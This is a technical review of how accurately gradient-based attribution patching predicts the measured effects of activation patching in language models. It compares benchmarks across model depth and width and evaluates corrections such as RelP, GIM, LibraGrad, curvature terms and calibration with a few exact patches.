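For most individual attention heads, the gradient still gives a good estimate of what an intervention would do, at least in models with up to 28 layers. The estimate is much less accurate for larger components, such as the residual stream, and for the few heads that matter most. It is less clear whether accuracy falls with depth, because one of the two main benchmarks shows a steep decline in some deeper models, the other shows no trend, and neither compares models that differ only in depth.

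Both benchmarks compare attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, with activation patching, which measures them.

### Correlations across eight models

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used a standard test called indirect object identification. After a prompt like "Then Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the model should predict "Anna". They wrote 100 pairs of prompts in which only the two names trade places. Their output score was the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

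They patched the residual stream and the output of each attention and feed-forward module. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the gradient estimates and the true effects, where 1 is perfect agreement up to a common scale.

| Model | Layers | Width | Attention | Feed-forward | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 0.981 | 0.507 | 0.728 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.753 |
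| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 0.961 | 0.551 | 0.671 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.695 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 24 | 896 | 0.933 | 0.717 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.391 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.230 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.740 |

The attention results fit the idea that gradients predict interventions less well in deeper models. In the GPT-2 family, the correlation falls from 0.979 at 12 layers to 0.961 at 24 and 0.461 at 36. The same three models don't show this pattern elsewhere. The feed-forward correlation rises at 24 layers and then falls sharply at 36, and the residual stream correlation is almost the same at 36 layers as at 12.

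Width explains the results about as well as depth does. Across the eight models, the attention results have a rank correlation of −0.85 with the number of layers and −0.78 with width. For the residual stream, the correlations are −0.41 with layers and −0.67 with width. The fall from 0.684 in Qwen2-0.5B to 0.230 in Qwen2-7B is hard to attribute to depth, because the larger model has only four more layers but is four times as wide. Qwen2-7B may also be an outlier, since even the corrected backward pass that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues propose works much worse on it than on the other seven models.

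The feed-forward column is especially hard to interpret because a Pearson correlation depends heavily on the largest effects. Suppose a model has twelve feed-forward modules. The true effects of eleven are evenly spaced from 0 to 0.1, and the gradient predicts them exactly. The twelfth has a true effect of 1, but the gradient predicts 0. The correlation is then −0.31. Something like this may be happening in GPT-2 Small, where the first feed-forward module acts as an extension of the word embedding and attribution patching estimates its effect poorly.

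Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe attribution patching as less reliable in deep models, but the works they cite for this claim don't establish it. Balduzzi and colleagues studied the gradients of small networks, mostly before training. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) tested attribution patching on language models of several sizes, but didn't separate the effect of depth from that of overall size.

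### Errors in the most influential heads

Zhang and Wang patched individual attention heads and measured how much each patch changed the log-probability the model gave the correct next word. For the five heads with the largest true effects, they averaged how far the gradient's predictions were off and expressed this as a percentage of the range of true effects.

The experiments used three tasks. The first was indirect object identification with swapped names, the second was factual recall, and the third was completing a date so that a war ended later than it began. For the second and third tasks, one word of the prompt was replaced with a random one.

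| Model | Layers | Indirect object | Factual recall | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 18.1% | – | 44.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22.3% | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 16.5% | 51.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 14.8% | 41.6% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 19.8% | 53.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | – | 60.8% | – |

The error shows no sign of a trend with depth on the indirect-object task, where its correlation with the number of layers is −0.03. On factual recall, the correlation is 0.08. On the date task, the error tends to fall with depth, but this is based on four models. The 7.4% error for one of them, Gemma-2-2B, is doubtful because Zhang and Wang also state that Gemma splits two-digit numbers in a way that makes the task unusable.

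In the only comparison within a model family, however, the error on factual recall rises by nine percentage points from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The larger model has 16 more layers, but it is also 56% wider.

The error in gradient-based predictions depends much more on the task than on the model. In Pythia-410M, it is three times as large on factual recall as on the indirect-object task. Of the heads that attribution patching ranked in the top five, 78–88% belonged there on the indirect-object task but only 31–47% did on factual recall. An analyst who relied on gradients for factual recall would therefore miss more than half of the most influential heads.

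For most heads, the error is small. Across all the heads in Pythia-410M, the median error on factual prompts was 4.1%. The large errors are concentrated in a few components, which tend to have large effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. In Zhang and Wang's indirect-object test of GPT-2 Small, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but the gradient underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

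### Why the benchmarks disagree

The two benchmarks mostly agree on the models they share. Both include GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Gemma-2-2B, and in both, attribution patching of attention does worst on Pythia-410M. The apparent effect of depth in the first benchmark comes mainly from GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B, which Zhang and Wang did not test. Their large model, Llama-3.1-8B, has more layers than Qwen2-7B but shows no comparable collapse.

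The measures also capture different things. Errors of scale don't affect a correlation, so estimates that were all ten times too small would still score 1. On Zhang and Wang's measure, that would be a serious error. But their measure covers only five heads, so it can't show whether the gradient wrongly gives large scores to many unimportant heads.

The choice of output score probably matters less. A logit difference is linear in the model's final logits, whereas a log-probability adds one more non-linear step. Zhang and Wang compared the two on neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M and found errors of 38.9% and 40.9%, a difference well within the margin of uncertainty.

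A more important difference is the size of the patched component. Attention modules contain many heads, so patching a whole module changes more of the network at once. To a first approximation, doubling the size of a patch doubles the gradient's estimate but quadruples its error. Kramár and colleagues accordingly recommend attribution patching for small components such as heads and neurons, and are less sure about whole layers. Zhang and Wang's median errors support this advice:

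| Component | GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | Pythia-410M (24) | Gemma-2-2B (26) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (28) | Pythia-2.8B (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 5.1% | 4.1% | 7.4% | 5.4% | – |
| Neuron, after its activation function | – | 4.3% | – | – | 6.2% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 32.8% | 35.2% | – | – | 35.4% |
| Whole feed-forward output | – | – | – | 45.6% | – |
| Residual stream | 42.1% | 45.4% | – | – | – |

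The error differs far more between rows than between columns. The two Pythia models, which have 24 and 32 layers, have practically the same error for neurons before the activation function. For neurons after the activation function, the error rises from 4.3% in the 24-layer model to 6.2% in the 32-layer model, a small increase but larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. The error for the residual stream is slightly higher in Pythia-410M than in GPT-2 Small, which has half as many layers, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

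### Curvature before and after the patch

Linearisation error comes from curvature, which can lie in the patched component or in the layers after it. Only curvature in those later layers could build up as a network gets deeper.

A single neuron shows how the two combine. Let z be the value entering the neuron's activation function f, and let g describe how the output score M depends on the result. Then M(z) = g(f(z)), and its second derivative is

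M″ = g″ · (f′)² + g′ · f″

The first term comes from the curvature of the later layers, and the second from the neuron's own curvature, f″.

Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature (M″) far exceeds the local curvature (f″) and barely correlates with it. When they corrected the gradient's estimates using f″ alone, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction. They concluded that most of the error arises downstream of the patched component.

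But this comparison is not a fair test of the local explanation. The neuron's own contribution to M″ is g′ · f″, and g′ varies between neurons because some affect the output much more than others. Zhang and Wang's formula for the local correction omits g′. We should therefore expect f″ to match M″ poorly, even if the neuron's own curvature matters most.

Patching a neuron before its activation function has exactly the same true effect as patching it afterwards, and the later layers are the same. But only patching before the function requires the gradient to extrapolate through it. In the error table, the median error for Pythia-2.8B is 35.4% when patching before the function and 6.2% when patching after it, so most of the error for neurons comes from extrapolating through the activation function. Kramár and colleagues patched neurons after the activation function for this reason.

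For patches to attention heads and the residual stream, Zhang and Wang argue that all of the error in the gradient's prediction must arise in later layers, because nothing non-linear separates the patch from the rest of the network. Depth could therefore increase the error. Zhang and Wang offer no guarantee that holds for any number of layers, because known upper bounds on the curvature of a stack of layers can grow multiplicatively as layers are added. However, growth in these bounds doesn't show that the curvature itself grows.

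The errors also look too regular to come from shattered gradients. For heads, the residual stream and neurons before the activation function, adding a curvature term computed at the starting point to the gradient's estimate removed more than half of the median error. This correction could hardly work so well if the gradient varied like noise between the two runs.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for influential components that attribution patching ranks too low. These false negatives are more harmful than false positives. An analyst can run a real intervention on any component that the gradient ranks highly, but has no reason to check one near the bottom of the list.

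One cause is the softmax in attention. An attention head scores each earlier word by comparing its key with a query from the current word, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) as its score changes. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so the gradient is close to zero when a head already gives a word almost all its attention.

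Suppose one word's attention score is 6 relative to the others. The head gives that word 99.8% of its attention, and the slope of the curve there is 0.0025. A patch that lowers the score to −2 cuts the attention weight to 11.9%, a change of −0.88. The gradient predicts a change of −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, which is about 45 times too small.

In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, many of the false negatives were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights substantially. Saturation in the patched head is local, so it could be just as severe in a shallow model. The two benchmarks patched attention outputs rather than queries and keys, so saturation can contribute to their errors only indirectly, through later heads that read the altered residual stream.

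Attribution patching remained useful in large models despite these false negatives. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, it found the most influential components with less compute than every other method Kramár and colleagues tested, except their own improved version of it. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. But the researchers tested only how well it ranked components, not how closely its estimates matched the size of the true effects.

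### Cancellation and self-repair

The second cause of false negatives is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is +0.1. Suppose the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, as −0.99. The estimated total is then +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

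Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on three neurons in Pythia-12B, the worst false negatives that their remedy for cancellation fixed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't account for it. They also found that cancellation depends on the prompts, and matters less when researchers average over many of them.

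Cancellation may be common, because later layers often compensate for changes in earlier ones. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of individual attention heads with output from unrelated text. In one example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but replacing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. This self-repair appeared in several model families and sizes, though it was rarely complete. It also varied widely from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

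Self-repair doesn't require many later layers. Rushing and Nanda observed it even for heads in the last layer, where the final LayerNorm can cause it alone. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream slightly shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that is left. Their formula for the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the direct effect)

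where S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit is 15 and the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this mechanism.

The gradient already includes how later layers respond to a small change, so it can be accurate even when those layers compensate. If they always cancelled 60% of any change, the gradient would correctly reflect the remaining 40%. Self-repair causes linearisation error only when the response isn't proportional to the change, for example because some neurons react only to large changes.

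At least one form of compensation appears to be close to proportional. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer just wrote. Scaling a layer's contribution anywhere from zero to twice its normal size changed the next layer's opposition to it almost linearly, so a gradient should capture much of that response. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain why attribution patching fails there.

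Self-repair is a separate problem for monitoring, and better gradients would not solve it, because activation patching also measures the effect that remains after later layers have compensated. A head that contributes heavily to an unsafe answer could have a small measured effect because other heads would have produced the same answer without it.

### Where in the model are the errors largest?

If distance to the output determined the error, attribution patching would be least accurate in the first layer and improve steadily with depth. Some results fit this pattern. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature changes along the path of a patch in GPT-2 Small, and their median estimate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested attribution patching on sparse features, which are directions in a model's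 activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. In the six-layer Pythia-70M, attribution patching was accurate for nearly all of these features but underestimated effects in the first feed-forward module and the early residual stream.

Other results don't fit. In Gemma-2-2B, the estimate of how quickly the curvature changes was roughly the same throughout the network. In Pythia-410M, the trouble was in the middle. Zhang and Wang computed a reliability score for each head, which is the size of the leading error term divided by the size of the gradient's estimate:

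|½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

H is again the matrix of second derivatives. A score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. Among the quarter of heads with the largest effects on the indirect-object task, the score peaked in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which contain the heads that carry out the task. The score only roughly predicts the actual error (rank correlation 0.48), but Zhang and Wang report that the largest errors occurred in the same layers.

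The error can grow towards the later layers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes tests on two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.089, which was not significant. For most changes to the instructions, the gradient estimated the effect reasonably well in the early layers but increasingly underestimated it in the later ones. For changes to direction words, it predicted a large positive effect, but the true effect was negative.

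A monitor's distance from the output is therefore a poor guide to how well its gradients predict the effect of an intervention. In Pythia-410M, a layer's role in the task seems to matter more.

### Removing LayerNorm

Researchers have long suspected LayerNorm of being a major source of error when gradients are used to predict the effects of patching the residual stream. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". A normalisation step's Jacobian removes only the part of a change that lies along the current residual stream. This is harmless for tiny changes, but patching the whole stream often rotates it by a large angle while leaving its length about the same. If the stream rotates by 60 degrees, the normalised vector loses half of its component in the original direction, while the gradient predicts no loss.

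Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this suspicion by removing LayerNorm. They replaced division by each vector's own standard deviation with division by a fixed average, which is linear. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model, so they converted one normalisation step at a time and trained the model briefly after each conversion. The method worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, raising the loss on text similar to the training data by no more than 0.1.

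They then compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 Small, using 480 indirect-object prompts and patching the residual stream before each layer. As a control, they gave another copy of the model the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorm.

Removing LayerNorm made no clear difference to total error. The average improvement over the 12 layers was −0.026, so the model without LayerNorm did very slightly worse, but the standard deviation across layers was 0.082, which makes the result indistinguishable from zero. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other non-linear parts of the transformer.

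Removing LayerNorm clearly worked, because the error of a simpler method, direct logit attribution, fell from 49% to exactly zero. That method estimates only a head's direct effect on the output, and the final LayerNorm is the only non-linear step on that path. Attribution patching also estimates effects that pass through every later attention and feed-forward module, and those remained as non-linear as before.

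One 12-layer model and one task aren't enough to show whether LayerNorm matters more in deeper networks. The extra training may also have changed other parts of the model in ways that offset the benefit. Baroni and colleagues released versions of GPT-2 Medium (24 layers), Large (36) and XL (48) without LayerNorm. Repeating the comparison on those models, with attention outputs included, would show whether LayerNorm causes the drop to 0.461 in GPT-2 Large.

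## Can a corrected backward pass restore accuracy?

Corrections to the backward pass make gradient estimates much more accurate in some settings, but none works everywhere. Changing how a single backward pass treats normalisation, activation functions and products adds almost no computation, and it helps most with feed-forward modules and the residual stream. Adding a curvature term removes most of the error on some tasks but very little on others. Most of these gains persist in larger models, though the remaining error can be large. For individual components, a few real interventions can now achieve more than an elaborate correction in the same computing time.

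### Averaging several gradients

SmoothGrad targets gradients that change erratically between neighbouring inputs. Its average over n noisy copies of the input x is

(1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

where each εₖ is a small random change. This takes n backward passes. If the erratic parts of the gradients are unrelated, 25 copies shrink them to about a fifth.

SmoothGrad would do little to improve attribution patching. It averages gradients over noisy copies around the starting point, but the effect of a patch depends on the gradients between the starting point and the patched value. If the output score curves steadily in one direction, this averaging leaves the gradient and its error almost unchanged.

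Integrated gradients takes its samples along the path instead. For a patch from a to a + δ, the estimate is

δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt

which equals the true effect exactly. In practice, the integral becomes a sum over S steps, which costs S backward passes. For saliency maps, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, use 50 steps.

Integrated gradients takes more compute when used for patching because every component needs its own path. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task by Zhang and Wang's estimate. Activation patching gives the exact answer in 1,024 forward passes, so there is no reason to replace it with integrated gradients here. Moving all components along their paths together needs only one pass per step, but each component's score then mixes its own effect with its interactions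 with the others.

Integrated gradients seems to help more in deeper image networks. When Woerl and colleagues measured seed noise, the method's advantage over plain input gradients was larger in ResNet101 than in ResNet18 on both datasets. SmoothGrad's advantage was larger in the deeper network only on CIFAR-10.

### Relevance propagation, rule by rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the idea of conservation: the relevance that a layer passes down to its inputs should add up to the relevance it received. In a transformer, this mostly amounts to an ordinary backward pass that treats some quantities as constants. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list these rules:

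| Part of the transformer | Forward computation | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | (x − mean) / s | Treat the scale s as a constant |
| Activation function | x · Φ(x) | Treat the multiplier Φ(x) as a constant |
| Gated product | u · v | Halve the gradient sent to each factor |
| Attention | A · V | Treat the attention weights A as constants |
| Linear layer | W · x | None, in the simplest version |

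Freezing the normalisation scale fixes the ordinary gradient's error when a patch rotates the residual stream without changing its length. The estimate for the normalisation step becomes exact, because the true scale doesn't change either. But the estimate is wrong when a patch does change the length. In the earlier self-repair example, removing a head lowered the logit by only 0.21, but freezing the scale would give an estimate of 0.5, the head's full direct effect.

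The rule for activation functions has a similar limitation. The common function GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. At z = 2, the true slope is 1.09 and the rule's slope is 0.98. If a patch lowers z from 2 to zero, the output falls by 1.95. The gradient predicts a fall of 2.17, while the rule predicts the fall exactly. If a patch raises z from 0.5 to 2, the output rises by 1.61, and the gradient's prediction of 1.30 is closer than the rule's 1.04.

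Many recent feed-forward modules contain gated products, which multiply two quantities computed from the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an input X = 3 that feeds two factors, 4X = 12 and 5X = 15. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient-based estimate is 360 because it counts X once through each factor. Halving the gradient corrects this.

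For smaller changes, halving the gradient makes the estimate worse. If X falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, but the gradient predicts 120 and the halved gradient only 60. For this kind of product, halving helps only when a patch removes more than half of the input. The rules for activations and products are therefore best suited to estimating the effect of removing a value, whereas patching usually replaces it with another value.

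### RelP

RelP applies these rules to attribution patching. It replaces the gradient ∇M with the coefficient ρ from the modified backward pass, so the estimate becomes ρ · δ. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the rules for normalisation and activation functions in every model, and the halving rule for gated products in the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, which have them. They left attention unchanged in all the models.

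The table shows how RelP changed the correlation with activation patching on the indirect-object task.

| Model | Layers | Attention | Feed-forward | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 24 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
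| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP raises the feed-forward correlation in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956, which is evidence against shattering. It still multiplies one matrix per layer across all 36 layers, and changes only how the backward pass treats normalisation and activation functions. Such a small change could hardly have restored the correlation if the gradients had turned into noise.

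RelP's gain doesn't consistently grow or shrink with model size. In the residual stream, it falls from 0.215 in GPT-2 Small to 0.113 in GPT-2 Large, but rises from 0.238 in the smaller Qwen2 model to 0.319 in the larger. In both families, RelP is less accurate in the residual stream of the larger models, and its accuracy in Qwen2-7B remains poor throughout. These correlations don't show whether RelP's estimates have the right magnitude.

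Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the rules separately, so it is unclear which one caused the improvement. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not clearly change the error of residual-stream estimates, which suggests that the activation rule matters too, although they measured total error rather than correlation.

RelP can also find circuits, which are small sets of components that reproduce a behaviour. On a subject-verb agreement task in Pythia-70M, its circuits were about as faithful to the model as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps.

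### LibraGrad

Mehri and colleagues arrived at nearly the same rules while studying saliency maps of vision transformers. They wanted the scores, including those of the network's bias terms, to add up to the output, a property called completeness. Scores computed by multiplying gradients by inputs have this property in networks of rectifiers and linear layers. When two such branches are multiplied together, the scores add up to twice the output. For LayerNorm they add up to almost zero, because multiplying its whole input by a constant leaves its output unchanged.

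LibraGrad freezes normalisation scales, activation multipliers and attention weights, and halves gated products. It still needs only one backward pass. Mehri and colleagues tested it by deleting parts of an image in order of their scores and measuring how much damage this did to accuracy. A higher result means that the map found the parts the network needed. These are averages over seven vision transformers:

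| Method | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25.4 | – |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 32.1 | – |
| Gradient × input | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| FullGrad+ (sums scores from every layer) | 40.6 | 64.2 |

In one of these models, EVA2-S, omitting the normalisation rule lowered FullGrad+'s result from 71.7 to 49.9, close to the 48.0 for ordinary gradients. Omitting the activation rule made almost no difference. The normalisation rule probably matters so much here because these scores multiply the gradient by the activation, the one direction that a normalisation step removes from the gradient. Attribution patching instead multiplies the gradient by δ, which usually points in a different direction.

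LibraGrad helps almost as much in a network twice as deep. On ImageNet photographs, it raised the FullGrad+ result by 18.9 points in ViT-B, which has 12 layers, and by 17.3 points in ViT-L, which has 24 layers and is also wider. However, these tests concern input attributions in image classifiers, and completeness alone doesn't guarantee that a score predicts the effect of an intervention.

### GIM and the effects of joint changes

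Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, also freezes the normalisation scale and halves products. It adds a correction for attention heads that draw the same information from several words. Suppose a head splits nearly all its attention equally between two words with a value of 1, and almost ignores a third word with a value of 0. Blocking either of the first two hardly changes the output, because the softmax shifts the attention to the other. Blocking both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

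The gradient of the output with respect to the attention score of word j is

s_j · Σₖ sₖ · (g_j − gₖ)

where s is a word's share of the attention and g is the derivative of the output with respect to that share. The two useful words have the same g, so their terms cancel. Only the third word contributes, and its share is tiny. GIM therefore halves the attention scores before recomputing the softmax for the backward pass, which spreads the attention more evenly. If the scores are 4, 4 and 0, the third word's share rises from 0.9% to 6.3%, and the gradient becomes several times larger.

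The near-zero gradient accurately estimated the effect of blocking one word alone, while GIM estimates the effect of changing several interacting attention scores together. This difference helps explain why two evaluations of GIM disagree.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on circuits. For each method, they kept the highest-ranked connections, replaced the rest with values from a contrasting prompt, and averaged the remaining performance across many circuit sizes. GIM scored 2.13, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching and 1.56 for the better version of integrated gradients.

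Zhang and Wang tested GIM on individual attention heads. For the five most influential heads, its error was significantly larger than that of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the error was 54.7% with GIM and 18.1% with attribution patching. Errors of scale can't fully explain GIM's larger error, because it also identified fewer of the most influential heads. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five heads overlapped with the true top five by 24%, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

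A result in the circuit benchmark suggests that the two tests measure different things. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, exact patching of one connection at a time scored only 1.21, while GIM scored 2.02. A method that perfectly predicted the effect of patching each connection alone would therefore have scored lower than GIM.

The circuit score can also exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that make the model's answer worse. On a second score, which measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's, GIM was barely better than attribution patching (0.07 against 0.08, where lower is better). Edin and colleagues consider this score flawed because it penalises methods that correctly identify harmful components.

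There are also reasons for caution about the component results. Zhang and Wang mention only the change to the softmax when describing their GIM test, so it is unclear whether they used the full method. In their separate comparison on Pythia-410M, which wasn't limited to the top five heads, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM may improve typical estimates while making the largest ones worse.

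To predict the effect of switching off one component, an operator needs its isolated effect. The joint effect is more useful for finding everything that could produce an unsafe answer, including backups. GIM assumes that a change affects all interacting attention scores at once. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and note that it is especially hard to check for early layers, because the number of paths to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth.

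When Edin and colleagues used GIM to score input words, its advantage over gradient × input shrank slightly in larger models. They removed the highest-ranked words and measured how far the output fell as a fraction of its original value. Averaged over six datasets, GIM's lead was 0.32 in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.26 in the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.42 at 2 billion parameters to 0.34 at 9 billion.

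### Adding curvature

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the leading term of the linearisation error:

∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H would be an enormous matrix for a large component, but the formula needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ. One backward pass computes the gradient ∇M, and a second differentiates the single number ∇M · δ to give Hδ.

The correction works well for small patches but can make the estimate worse for large ones. For example, the output score M(a) = 1 − e^(−a) has a gradient of 1 and a second derivative of −1 at a = 0. If a patch changes a from 0 to δ, the gradient estimate of its effect is δ, and the corrected estimate is δ − δ²/2.

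| Estimate | Backward passes | Patch of size 1 | Patch of size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| One-step correction | 2 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Three-step correction | 6 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, six steps | 6 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| True effect | – | 0.63 | 0.95 |

For the small patch, the one-step correction reduces the error from 0.37 to 0.13. For the large patch, it increases the error from 2.05 to 2.45 and gives the wrong sign, because the curvature at the starting point doesn't last for the whole path.

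The multi-step correction divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each one:

Σₖ [∇M(aₖ) · (δ/K) + ½ (δ/K)ᵀ H(aₖ) (δ/K)]

Here aₖ is the activation at the start of step k. The multi-step correction takes 2K backward passes, and the upper limit on its error falls as 1/K². Integrated gradients did better in the example, but at ten backward passes per head, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between the two methods in seven of nine comparisons, and the multi-step correction did better in the other two.

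The table gives the error for the five most influential heads with the gradient alone, with one step and with five steps.

| Model | Layers | Indirect object | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 18.1% → 12.0% → 3.0% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22.3% → 47.5% → 18.0% | 68.7% → 65.6% → 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 16.5% → 9.1% → 6.6% | 51.7% → 43.2% → 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 14.8% → 5.7% → 2.9% | 41.6% → 35.8% → 32.1% |
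| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 19.8% → 8.4% → 3.5% | 53.2% → 50.5% → 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | – | 60.8% → 57.0% → 56.9% |

On the indirect-object task, the gain holds in the largest model tested. Five steps removed 82% of the error in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 84% in GPT-2 Small. The exception is Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubled the error, as in the example with the large patch. On factual recall, the gain is small in every model and shrinks within the Gemma family, from 21% of the error in the smaller model to 6% in the larger one.

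The remaining errors on factual recall may not be linearisation error. With enough steps, both integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should approach the true effect. On factual recall, the two methods agree to within about half a percentage point in every model where Zhang and Wang ran both, yet both are 32–64% off. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.3% to 18.5% when integrated gradients went from 10 steps to 35. One possible explanation is that the patching runs and the gradient methods measured slightly different changes. If so, the large errors on factual recall exaggerate how badly gradients predict interventions.

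### When is a correction worth its cost?

Zhang and Wang suggest using their reliability score, the size of the curvature term relative to the gradient's estimate, to decide which components to correct. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

An analyst who has computed the score already has the one-step correction. Flagging therefore saves computation only if the next step takes more computation than that correction, as a multi-step correction or a real patch would.

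Computing the curvature term for many components also takes a separate Hessian-vector product for each one. Zhang and Wang describe obtaining all the corrections from one shared product, but each component's part of that product also includes its interactions with every other patched component. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that these interactions were typically 77 times as large as a head's own curvature across all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, and about six times as large with 32 heads.

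The correction takes so much computation that patching the component is usually faster. In the same paper's timings on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 real patches, partly because only the patches ran in batches. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, correcting 256 neurons in five steps took 169 seconds on the indirect-object task, while exactly patching all 14,336 neurons took 125 seconds.

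### Calibrating with a few exact measurements

The method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, published in October 2026, is called Guided-AP. It relies on the fact that many components' errors on one prompt have the same sign. For each layer, it spends 256 real patches in two ways. It sorts the neurons into eight groups by the size of their gradient estimates and patches 64 neurons drawn equally from all groups. The median error in this sample becomes a correction c, which Guided-AP adds to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron:

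∇M · δ + c

The other 192 patches measure the effects of the neurons with the largest estimates, and these measurements replace the gradient's predictions. In total, the procedure needs one backward pass and 256 patched forward passes.

Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time on patching the largest estimates alone. The gain roughly holds in larger models, even though 256 patches cover only 1% of the neurons in a layer of Qwen3-32B. In that model, patching the largest estimates alone took 6 to 15 times as long to match Guided-AP's accuracy.

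The correction must come from a representative sample of neurons. Taking it from the neurons with the largest estimates instead made the error worse in eight of nine settings.

These experiments also show that plain attribution patching can be accurate for neurons in a deep model. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and the researchers tested three of them, including one about a quarter of the way up. On two of three tasks, the total error before any correction was at most 2% of the total true effect. Gradient estimates for small components can therefore stay accurate even with dozens of layers after them, although these experiments don't isolate the effect of depth.

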